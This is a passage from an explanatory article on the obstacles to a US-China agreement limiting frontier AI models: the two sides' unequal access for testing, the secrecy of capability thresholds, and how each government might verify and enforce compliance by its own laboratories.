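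Testing abilities directly would be fairer, but the two sides have unequal access to each other's models. British and American testers can download and examine many of China's best models without asking Beijing. Chinese officials asked for access to Claude Mythos and did not get it, according to ChinaFile. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a system's safety without access to it, but people in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. The NSA's tests for hacking ability are classified, partly because the thresholds could reveal what American cyber forces can do. The two governments might therefore agree on a limit but be unable to show each other how they measured it.

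Published weights do not solve the problem for Washington either, because they contain no information about the next model. American inspectors would need to see unreleased systems in Hangzhou and Beijing, and Chinese inspectors would expect the same access in San Francisco. Both would see valuable trade secrets. A neutral team could test each model and report only whether it passed, but each government would still have to trust that the other country's laboratories had handed over their best models.

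### Could Beijing make its own companies comply?

Beijing could probably stop the leading companies if Xi wanted it to. Only a few Chinese firms have enough chips to train a frontier model, and all depend on officials for a filing, a stock market listing or permission to take foreign money. The authorities also kept two founders of Manus from leaving the country while investigating the company's sale.

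Checking whether the companies had obeyed would be harder. The CAC's filing procedure would miss any model that a company kept in-house. Some of the computing takes place in Malaysia, where Chinese inspectors would need the host government's consent. Provincial officials who have invested in a local laboratory would be reluctant to report it. An agreement would give Beijing a reason to build the testing agency it lacks, and Asia Society hopes the talks themselves will push both governments in that direction.

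Washington would also have trouble keeping a promise. It used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, but training requires no federal licence, and the White House safety accord is voluntary. A company could go to court to challenge an order to stop training. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether the next president or a judge might undo the deal, while the Americans would want to know what a laboratory in Hangzhou was doing with undeclared chips.
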